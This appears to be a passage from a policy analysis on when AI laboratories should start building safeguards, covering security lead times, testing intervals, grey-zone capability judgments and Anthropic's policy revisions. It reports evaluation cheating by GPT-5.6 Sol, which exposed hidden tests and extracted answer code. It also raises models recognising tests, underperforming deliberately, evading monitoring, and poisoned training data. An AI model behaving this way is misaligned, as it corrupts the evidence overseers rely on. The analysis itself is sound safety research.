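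Later estimates range from about two to five years. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Her group, the SL5 Task Force, wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years, and she thought the effort was "probably about three years late". Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a two-to-three-year government programme, with secure data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimated that research and development alone would take up to five years. All these estimates come from people arguing for more spending on security, and they can't be checked against a finished project because nobody has yet built SL5.

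The reasons for the delay are more persuasive than the totals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, covers only the parts of SL5 that laboratories must plan years ahead, including buildings and chips. The rooms that hold the weights need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors. Designers settle a chip's security features early, so a laboratory that asks for changes later cannot influence that generation. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on the host computer, and an attacker who takes over the host may defeat it.

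Money can't shorten every part of the work. Training data from outside can contain hidden attacks on the model, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method reliably detects them when the adversary is sophisticated. Nobody can say when researchers will solve this detection problem, so there is no defensible value of $L$ to put in the formula for it. Laboratories may also lack the legal power to vet their staff as thoroughly as a government would.

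The Task Force proposes that laboratories do the slow work early, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding that they need it. Nevo argues for the same kind of option, partly because having the tools ready doesn't slow down AI development, whereas using all of them might. This approach needs two triggers, one for starting the preparation and one for starting the switch. The first calculation used a 2,000-hour horizon to represent "most of a laboratory's research". Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, the whole job takes three years, including six months for the switch, and testing and deciding together take four months before each stage. The preparation should then have started at a horizon of about 2 hours, and the switch should start at about 350 hours.

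GPT-5 passed the first of those levels in August 2025. A laboratory that did not start the work until September 2026, with the best models at about 40 hours, would finish in September 2029. That is three months before models reach 2,000 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 14 months after if it is four, and about 20 months after if it is three. RAND generally advises organisations to finish one security level before paying for the next. But it says those that need to climb several levels in a few years should start the slow parts of the higher levels straight away. By these figures, that includes any laboratory near the frontier.

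Lower levels of security also take time. ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's safety levels, required security against criminals, terrorists and most insiders, though not against states that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or something close to it. In a company of 2,000, that is 100 to 200 people, whom it has to find, vet and train. All of Anthropic's models were still on ASL-2 when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, 20 months after first publishing it. That is weaker evidence of how long ASL-3 takes, because the company didn't need ASL-3 until a model came close to the relevant threshold.

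A small company may find this harder. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director, mentions frontier developers with fewer than 30 employees. One person had told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean halting research and moving the entire team onto security. A start trigger calculated for Google would therefore be too late for such a company, unless it can buy the protection. But Painter has also seen companies hire more security and safety staff after adopting capability thresholds, because managers realised that this work could one day hold up their next model. Some companies apparently get part of the intended effect of a start trigger from the threshold alone.

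Temporary measures can shorten the lead time. If a model needed ASL-3 before the company was ready, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed simpler substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else, or blocking some of the model's answers. These substitutes are valuable when a trigger comes late, but they are much less plausible at SL5, where an isolated network is already part of the standard and takes years to build properly.

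Hardware for verifying an international agreement probably has one of the longest lead times, since engineers must design it into chips and manufacturers must then replace many of the chips already in use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that an American government project to build AGI include a separate team for this work from the start. The team could learn whether verification is feasible before diplomats have to rely on it.

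The agreement itself may take even longer. In 2023 one researcher estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules against dangerous training runs, based on how long earlier agreements took. Nuclear arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow took an average of 3.4 years to negotiate. Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power took 3.2 years, and the inspection agreements that richer countries made under the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 9.4. The weighted average of five such groups was 4.5 years. The researcher cut this to about four, reasoning that frightened governments would hurry, and gave a 90% chance that the true figure lies between two and eight.

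The inspection agreements have a large effect on this average, which would be about 3.3 years without them. The estimate also leaves out the time before policymakers and the public are worried enough to make extreme measures possible. Even at that point, with advocates pushing hard, the researcher saw only a 40% chance of serious negotiations. There may also be a delay after signing. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997.

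If the horizon doubles every four months, models reach 2,000 hours in July 2028, less than two years away. Even if both governments were already alarmed enough and negotiated seriously, the estimate implies a chance of less than 5% that they would sign in time, though they could reach an informal understanding much sooner. A start trigger also works differently for governments than for a company. A law can require a laboratory to begin construction when a model reaches 10 hours, but it can't make two governments alarmed enough to negotiate. It can require them to prepare, for example by funding verification research or setting up an inspectorate. An inspectorate can exist before the treaty it enforces, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

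### Testing intervals and safety buffers

The delay $R$ depends mostly on how often a laboratory tests its models. If it tests every three months and needs another month to run the tests and decide, a model that passes the trigger just after one round can go unnoticed for almost four months, the figure in the example above.

Developers have often set the interval between tests by *effective compute*, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In Hastings-Woodhouse's comparison of the frameworks before their 2025 revisions, OpenAI tested at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, OpenAI would test about every 4 months, Anthropic every 7 or 8 and Google DeepMind every 10. If progress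 became twice as fast, those intervals would halve without anyone rewriting the policy, which is an advantage over a fixed schedule.

An interval based on compute doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore also called for full testing once six months' worth of these improvements had accumulated. The company counted them in months because it had no good way to measure them, so even a policy based on capabilities needed a calendar deadline. Anthropic aimed to finish the testing and reach a decision within about a month.

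So up to seven months could pass between one round of testing and the decision after the next. In the earlier example, where the doubling time is four months, raising $R$ from four months to seven lowers the start trigger from 10 hours to about 6. More frequent testing lets a laboratory start later with the same margin of safety, and is likely to cost far less than starting a large construction project early.

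The same delay explains why a laboratory needs a *safety buffer*, a gap between the level at which a test triggers an alarm and the level thought dangerous. A horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 3.4 in seven months. A laboratory that tests a model at 100 hours and declares it safely below the threshold of 160 could therefore have a model at more than 300 hours by its next decision. To avoid that, it should set the alarm at about 48 hours. The alarm should be at about 32 hours if the doubling time is three months, and at 80 if it is seven. A buffer fixed in hours, or as a ratio, gives the laboratory less time when progress is faster.

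Buffers also have to allow for what happens to a model after testing. Anthropic left headroom in case a customer fine-tuned a model, or a thief improved a stolen one, enough to reach the threshold months later. It admitted that these effects were very hard to estimate. If a model was only just below the threshold for ASL-3, the policy let the company limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 measures were in place. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. How well this last rule works depends on what tests can show.

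Hastings-Woodhouse wants a second kind of buffer, between the capabilities that technical staff must report and those that would halt development. Staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Leaders would then hear about a worrying ability while they still had time to think. But a generous buffer produces many reports about models that turn out to be harmless, and people who get too many false alarms stop reading the reports.

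Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, had an early checkpoint that was close to a start trigger for automated research. The checkpoint was the ability to complete, without help, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By then, the company aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard or be close to it, and would begin testing for the full research thresholds. But the two-to-eight-hour range was too wide for a start trigger. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or eight months if the doubling time is four months, and a company that wanted to delay could reasonably argue for the upper end.

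### A flood plan that works this way

London's flood planners have used start triggers for more than a decade. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects the city from storm tides. Its designers built it to last 60 years, using climate assumptions from the early 1970s. By 2003, when planners began the project that became the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, they doubted those assumptions and expected a major change to the defences to take 20 to 30 years, according to GIZ (2024), the German development agency. They would be decades late if they waited until the barrier was no longer good enough, but if they built for the worst forecast immediately, they might spend heavily on defences that nobody needed for a century.

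So the plan ties the timing of the works to changes in the river. A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows the reasoning. Planners choose an indicator, such as sea level, and the value by which the intervention must be finished. They use the indicator's past record to estimate when it will reach that value, then subtract the time needed for planning and construction to get the decision point. Because the estimate is uncertain, the diagram also marks an earlier decision point in case the sea rises faster. The earlier point comes from the same calculation as the start trigger with a cautious doubling time.

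Builders will raise the defences downstream of the barrier in two stages, the first by 0.3 or 0.6 metres depending on the place. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the plan, gives the threshold for this work: when the water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. Engineers have to estimate this level from records and models because it is too rare to read off a gauge. Another indicator is how often the barrier closes. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that closing it too often leaves too little time for maintenance and makes it less reliable. The planners want no more than about 50 closures a year on average.

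The plan also has dates, which the planners revise. On current projections, the barrier's replacement or upgrade must be working by 2070. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline for choosing among the options from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. This allows 30 years instead of 20, the high end of the original estimate rather than the low end. All seven options remain open until the decision, and the agency will reassess them by 2030. SL5's advocates want to take a similar approach to laboratories, paying for the preparation now and deciding later whether to use it.

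AI is harder to plan for than flooding on the Thames in several ways. A horizon that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold during a three-year construction project, while sea level changes far less in 30 years, so an error in the AI forecast matters far more. A laboratory also has a stake in the result, because it loses money if a trigger fires, and it holds most of the evidence about its own models. Nobody has yet shown how to build all of SL5, whereas London's engineers know how to build a barrier. Finally, a laboratory can't get stolen weights back, but London can rebuild and raise the Thames defences if they fail.

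AI is easier than flood defence in one respect. A city stays exposed to floods until its new barrier is finished, but a company or a government can stop training more capable models until a safeguard is ready. A late safeguard therefore leaves the world exposed only if developers carry on without it.

The planners' habit of checking their assumptions would also work well for AI, provided that regulators check much more often. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* reports that a ten-year review in 2021 confirmed that sea level rise had accelerated and that climate change was wearing out the defences sooner. Ten years is between a third and a half of the time that a major change to the defences takes. In the same proportion, regulators would need to review the trigger for a safety measure with a 12-month lead time every four to six months. That may still be too slow, since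 the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by more than a year between August and November 2026.

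## Judging whether a threshold has been reached

Start triggers and safety buffers help only if someone can tell how capable a model is. That becomes hard once models pass the easy tests and enter a *grey zone*, where tests can't show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

### Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic's models have been in the grey zone for biology since at least May 2025. The company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below this threshold to need only ASL-2, its ordinary protections. But the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected a model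 to approach or cross the threshold soon. It therefore decided to put its next top model under the stricter ASL-3 protections, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

That model was Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution and kept testing. Anthropic observed that working out a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to the threshold. The delay $R$ in the formula for start triggers is therefore likely to grow just when a laboratory has the least time to spare.

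The precaution was a fairly small burden, at least for users. Anthropic added classifiers, which are AI systems that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. These moderately increased computing costs. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the model's weights. Because weight files are very large, the limit would slow down a thief copying them and give the company more time to notice. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Claude Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

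Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic still had no clear answer. It wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. That same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". That rating takes safeguards into account, so it doesn't settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. Other developers had the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

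### The wet-lab trial

When it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, the obvious test is to watch novices try real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, supported by Anthropic, and describes it as the largest and longest so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without guidance, four hours a day, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

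The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

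Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, but it might have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it.

The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but poor evidence about a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Three more completions in the AI group would have moved its success rate from 21% below the internet group's to 38% above it.

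The participants may also not have got everything they could from the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might practise for longer. But the study gave everyone an equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, while a real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and do the full tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

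Such trials are harder to speed up than to enlarge. This one ended on 22 August 2025, two weeks after participants got access to GPT-5, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, which no participant had used. Anthropic said the evidence remains ambiguous partly because these studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the studies finish.

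The delay matters more for a reassuring result than for an alarming one. A finding that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal would have been a good reason to protect every stronger model since, but a finding that they helped only a little cannot show that a stronger model is safe. A laboratory could reduce the delay by starting a new group of participants every few months with its newest unreleased model, but the results would still arrive months after the model.

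### What the measurer's choices do to a reading

Software and research tasks take less time to test than virology, but the results can depend heavily on how testers score them. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected more cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, than in any other public model it had tested on its usual set-up. For example, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

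| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The illustrative threshold is 160 hours, with an alarm at 48 hours for a doubling time of four months. GPT-5.6 Sol is well below the alarm, between the alarm and the threshold, or past the threshold, depending on which row of the table is used.

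None of these treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success gives credit for the wrong skill, though skill at getting around restrictions is also a concern for anyone supervising the model. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment therefore depended partly on a forecast, even though capability thresholds are supposed to make forecasts less important.

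The test also has too few long tasks to measure long horizons precisely. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. One more success on those five tasks changes their success rate by 20 percentage points. METR (2026) had warned in its February progress report that models had nearly outgrown its newly expanded task suite.

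Horizons below the ceiling are also uncertain, but less so. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If horizons double every four months, a model would then reach a threshold one and a half to two months earlier. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date by nearly five months.

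Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mainly affects the early part of the trend, because above 30 minutes, where any useful threshold now lies, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

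The longer tasks in METR's November update help with the ceiling, but Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in its title that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that, besides failing to design useful evaluations, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. A test made mostly of such tasks will therefore tend to exaggerate how close a model is to replacing researchers, who also have to choose which questions are worth asking. A regulator also can't count on METR to have a figure for each new model, since METR says it may take some time to measure a release or may skip it.

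A test's result depends on its set-up as well as its scoring. METR believes that the prompts in its testing software and the wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Hong and colleagues warn that their trial may not show what models can do with extra software, such as tools that automate laboratory work. For a safety threshold, testers should give a model the best software available, because a laboratory using the model for its own research, or anyone who steals it, will do the same.

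### Deciding without knowing

Somebody still has to decide whether to apply the safeguards. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has passed the threshold, $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_m$ the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_f$, and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$. The developer should therefore act when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

The same balance gave the best deadline when the arrival date was uncertain. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/10, so the developer should act whenever the probability is above 10%, even if it thinks the model is probably not dangerous.

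The rule also explains what happened to the biology tests. Suppose an examiner starts with a 20% probability that a model has reached the threshold. A model that has reached it would pass a quick test 95% of the time, but a model that is knowledgeable and hasn't reached it would still pass 80% of the time. If the model fails, the probability drops to about 6% and the developer can carry on as before. If it passes, the probability rises only to about 23%. The test is therefore better at ruling out the capability than confirming it. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly recognise tests, which makes a low score less informative too. If dangerous models deliberately underperformed often enough to pass only 80% of the time, a failure would leave the probability at 20%.

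The wet-lab trial can go through the same rule, provided that somebody puts a number on "significantly assist". A lognormal curve fitted to the pooled estimate gives these probabilities for the mid-2025 models:

| If "significantly assist" means that the chance of success at a typical task is | Probability that the models had reached it | Act if a miss is nine times as costly? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times as high | about 41% | Yes |
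| At least twice as high | about 13% | Yes |
| At least three times as high | about 1% | No |

These figures apply only to novices doing single laboratory tasks, and success at one such task is much less than building a weapon requires. But they show that the trial was more useful than its headline result suggests. Anthropic could have drawn a definite conclusion from it if its threshold had included a number.

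The same probability can justify one safeguard but not another, because some safeguards do more harm than others when they aren't needed. A needless filter annoys some biologists, whereas a needless year-long halt could make a company lose its place in the market. If a miss is 99 times as bad as needless filtering, the developer should switch on the filters at a probability of 1%. If a miss is only three times as bad as a needless halt, the developer should halt at 25%. At the 23% in the example, the filters should already be on, but development could continue because the probability is just below 25%. A yes-or-no finding on the threshold doesn't allow for these separate decisions.

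False alarms also harm the public. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. This is partly why safeguards that a developer can later remove, like Anthropic's filters, should require less evidence than laws, which are hard to repeal.

"Cannot rule out" is a rule of the same kind. If a company applies safeguards unless it is 95% confident that a model is below the threshold, it applies them whenever $p$ exceeds 5%, which treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At 90% confidence, the ratio is nine. Companies that use the phrase rarely say how confident they would need to be, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is strict or lax.

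A larger drawback is that the rule produces weak evidence of danger. Anthropic had hoped that when its models reached a threshold, it could use what it had learned to persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says that this mostly didn't happen, because its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". This problem is inherent in the rule, because a company that puts the probability at 23% is right to switch on its filters even though a sceptical minister can correctly reply that the model is probably harmless.

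If a company's quick tests can't show that one model is below the threshold, they probably won't show it for later models either. The safeguards then stay on, and the threshold no longer gives any warning that the danger has grown. It would help if companies published, with each new model, the estimated probability that it has reached the threshold. A minister could then see a rise from 23% to 60%, for example, even though the safeguards had been on the whole time.

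### Who should make the call

The developer knows most about its own models and can act fastest, but it also loses money if it declares a threshold crossed. Its staff can be poor judges even when they are trying to be accurate. METR (2026) did not think the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to, among other things, the size and framing of a staff survey and an argument that overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

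Anthropic and the outside evaluator METR reached different judgments about research automation. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not believe that its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

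Anthropic's own position changed at about the same time. In the filing for its stock market listing in early November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the redacted report. Within about three months, people who had read the same policy variously concluded that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, might be about to reach it, or had already passed it.

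METR's access had limits that a regulator should not accept. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The company's fear of helping its competitors is a serious reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from an official who can keep it confidential. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised that the company will provide its own analysis of where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

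OpenAI had even more control over the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, and it had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. It considers such evaluations a step forward but warns readers not to treat this one as robust formal oversight.

A government institute could have a legal right to see the evidence and publish its conclusion, and it could compare laboratories that won't show their data to each other. But it would depend on a government that wanted to know whether a threshold had been reached. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. An institute may also struggle to hire people who understand the newest training methods as well as the laboratories' staff do.

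A combination of judges is probably safer than any one judge, if safeguards apply as soon as either the developer or an outside examiner puts the probability that a model has crossed the threshold above the agreed level. Suppose each misses 30% of real crossings and raises a false alarm for 20% of models below the threshold, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can trigger the safeguards, they miss 9% of crossings, but 36% of models below the threshold get safeguards they don't need. If both have to agree, false alarms fall to 4% but misses rise to 51%. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm and a given model has a 20% chance of having crossed, the expected harm is about twice as high when both have to agree as when either can trigger the safeguards. Two judges who rely on the same redacted data will make some of the same mistakes, so the real advantage is smaller.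 The government institute could then settle disputes about removing safeguards, which are less urgent than disputes about applying them.

### Models that never leave the company

Whoever judges whether a threshold has been reached has to examine models before release. For a threshold about helping the public make weapons, testing just before release may be early enough, provided that the weights are secure. For automated research or the theft of weights, the danger begins once a capable model exists inside the company. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it does with its other frontier models.

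Leaving out internal models can change whether a threshold appears to have been reached. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had become at least 1.5 times as fast, and in the documentation for its Haiku model it estimated about 1.7. METR calculated 1.9 from the company's benchmark scores, and Infobae reports that this figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The earliest of these estimates is right at the example threshold of 1.5 times the old pace, and the latest is well above it.

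Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models, and the company plans to publish one every three to six months. At a doubling time of four months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports. Capabilities could therefore pass through an entire safety buffer while an examiner waits for the next report. Testing at release has a deeper problem, because a model might seem to behave well only because it has learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR says traditional testing before release can't rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. An examiner needs that access, including records of what the model did inside the laboratory, from the time the laboratory begins using the model.

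## What companies did when their thresholds drew near

An examiner can only report that a model has crossed a threshold, or may have. The company then has to add safeguards, stop work or change its policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced that choice in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's case is easier to follow because the company published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of changes.

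### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic modelled its first policy loosely on the American government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher AI Safety Level, or ASL, required stricter protections for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to protect them.

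Anthropic also described what a pause would involve. If a test raised an alarm and the next level's protections weren't ready, the company would stop training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and its chief executive and head of security would consider whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

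The main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

Anthropic had left the higher levels mostly undefined. Biosafety laboratories know which germs their top level is for, but nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model, and Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and ASL-5 before training any ASL-4 model. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic applied the promise to ASL-4's protections as well as its capabilities. This worked like a start trigger, because each level's rules had to be written before training began at the level below.

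Anthropic changed these promises several times. Most of the changes below come from its own changelog. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception for competitors grew.

| Version | Date | Main changes affecting timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if protections aren't ready, and to define each level before training models at the one below |
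| 2.0 | October 2024 | Drops the fixed safety buffer; allows weaker safeguards if a competitor is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the general promise to pause with narrower conditions for delay |
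| 3.4 | July 2026 | Specifies that the research threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is speeding it up a great deal |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. It dropped the promise to define levels in advance because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. In the same version it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its research threshold into two, so it did describe some of the capabilities beyond ASL-3. But as Williams and Freund note, it never clearly defined the protections that ASL-4 would require.

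The timing is harder to defend. The promise would have come due at about the time Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic dropped it less than two months before then. It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated that standard. Each decision may have been right, but a company that changes its requirements just before they apply can't expect outsiders to trust that it will keep the remaining ones.

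### From commitments to recommendations

In version 3.0, Anthropic still maps capabilities to safeguards, but in two separate lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, including security against state-backed thieves. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors had none, whereas it now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

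Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
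- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic is ahead, with a careful competitor two months behind and a careless one four months behind. The first promise doesn't apply because competitors are close, and the second doesn't apply because one of them is careless. Anthropic would have no obligation to delay, even though this is probably the most dangerous of the likely situations. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, partly because it judges that its own models add little to that risk, it must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the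 report.

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy because its test results were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the higher requirements would be difficult to meet alone. It decided against keeping the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, because that would have defeated the policy's purpose.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month, a year before it took effect and three months before the company activated ASL-3. He has a stake in how the change is judged, but his account includes some unflattering details about the company.

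Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best when the target was difficult but achievable. ASL-3 required Claude to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, on questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had to build classifiers, fit them into its products, keep their running costs down, deal with customers whose harmless questions they blocked, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude used them too. These jobs fell to departments with different managers and priorities. The departments cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to the goal. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant, though he is less sure that this was worth the effort.

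Karnofsky thinks the effect on security was mixed. The policy led Anthropic to strengthen its security more aggressively and to limit how fast data could leave its servers. But it may also have distracted from many small, dull improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 meant stopping skilled employees who had authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had.

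The distant thresholds had a worse effect. People generally understood the next level to require protection from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would trigger it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be much the same. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to declare that models had not crossed the threshold. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he didn't want it to work under that pressure.

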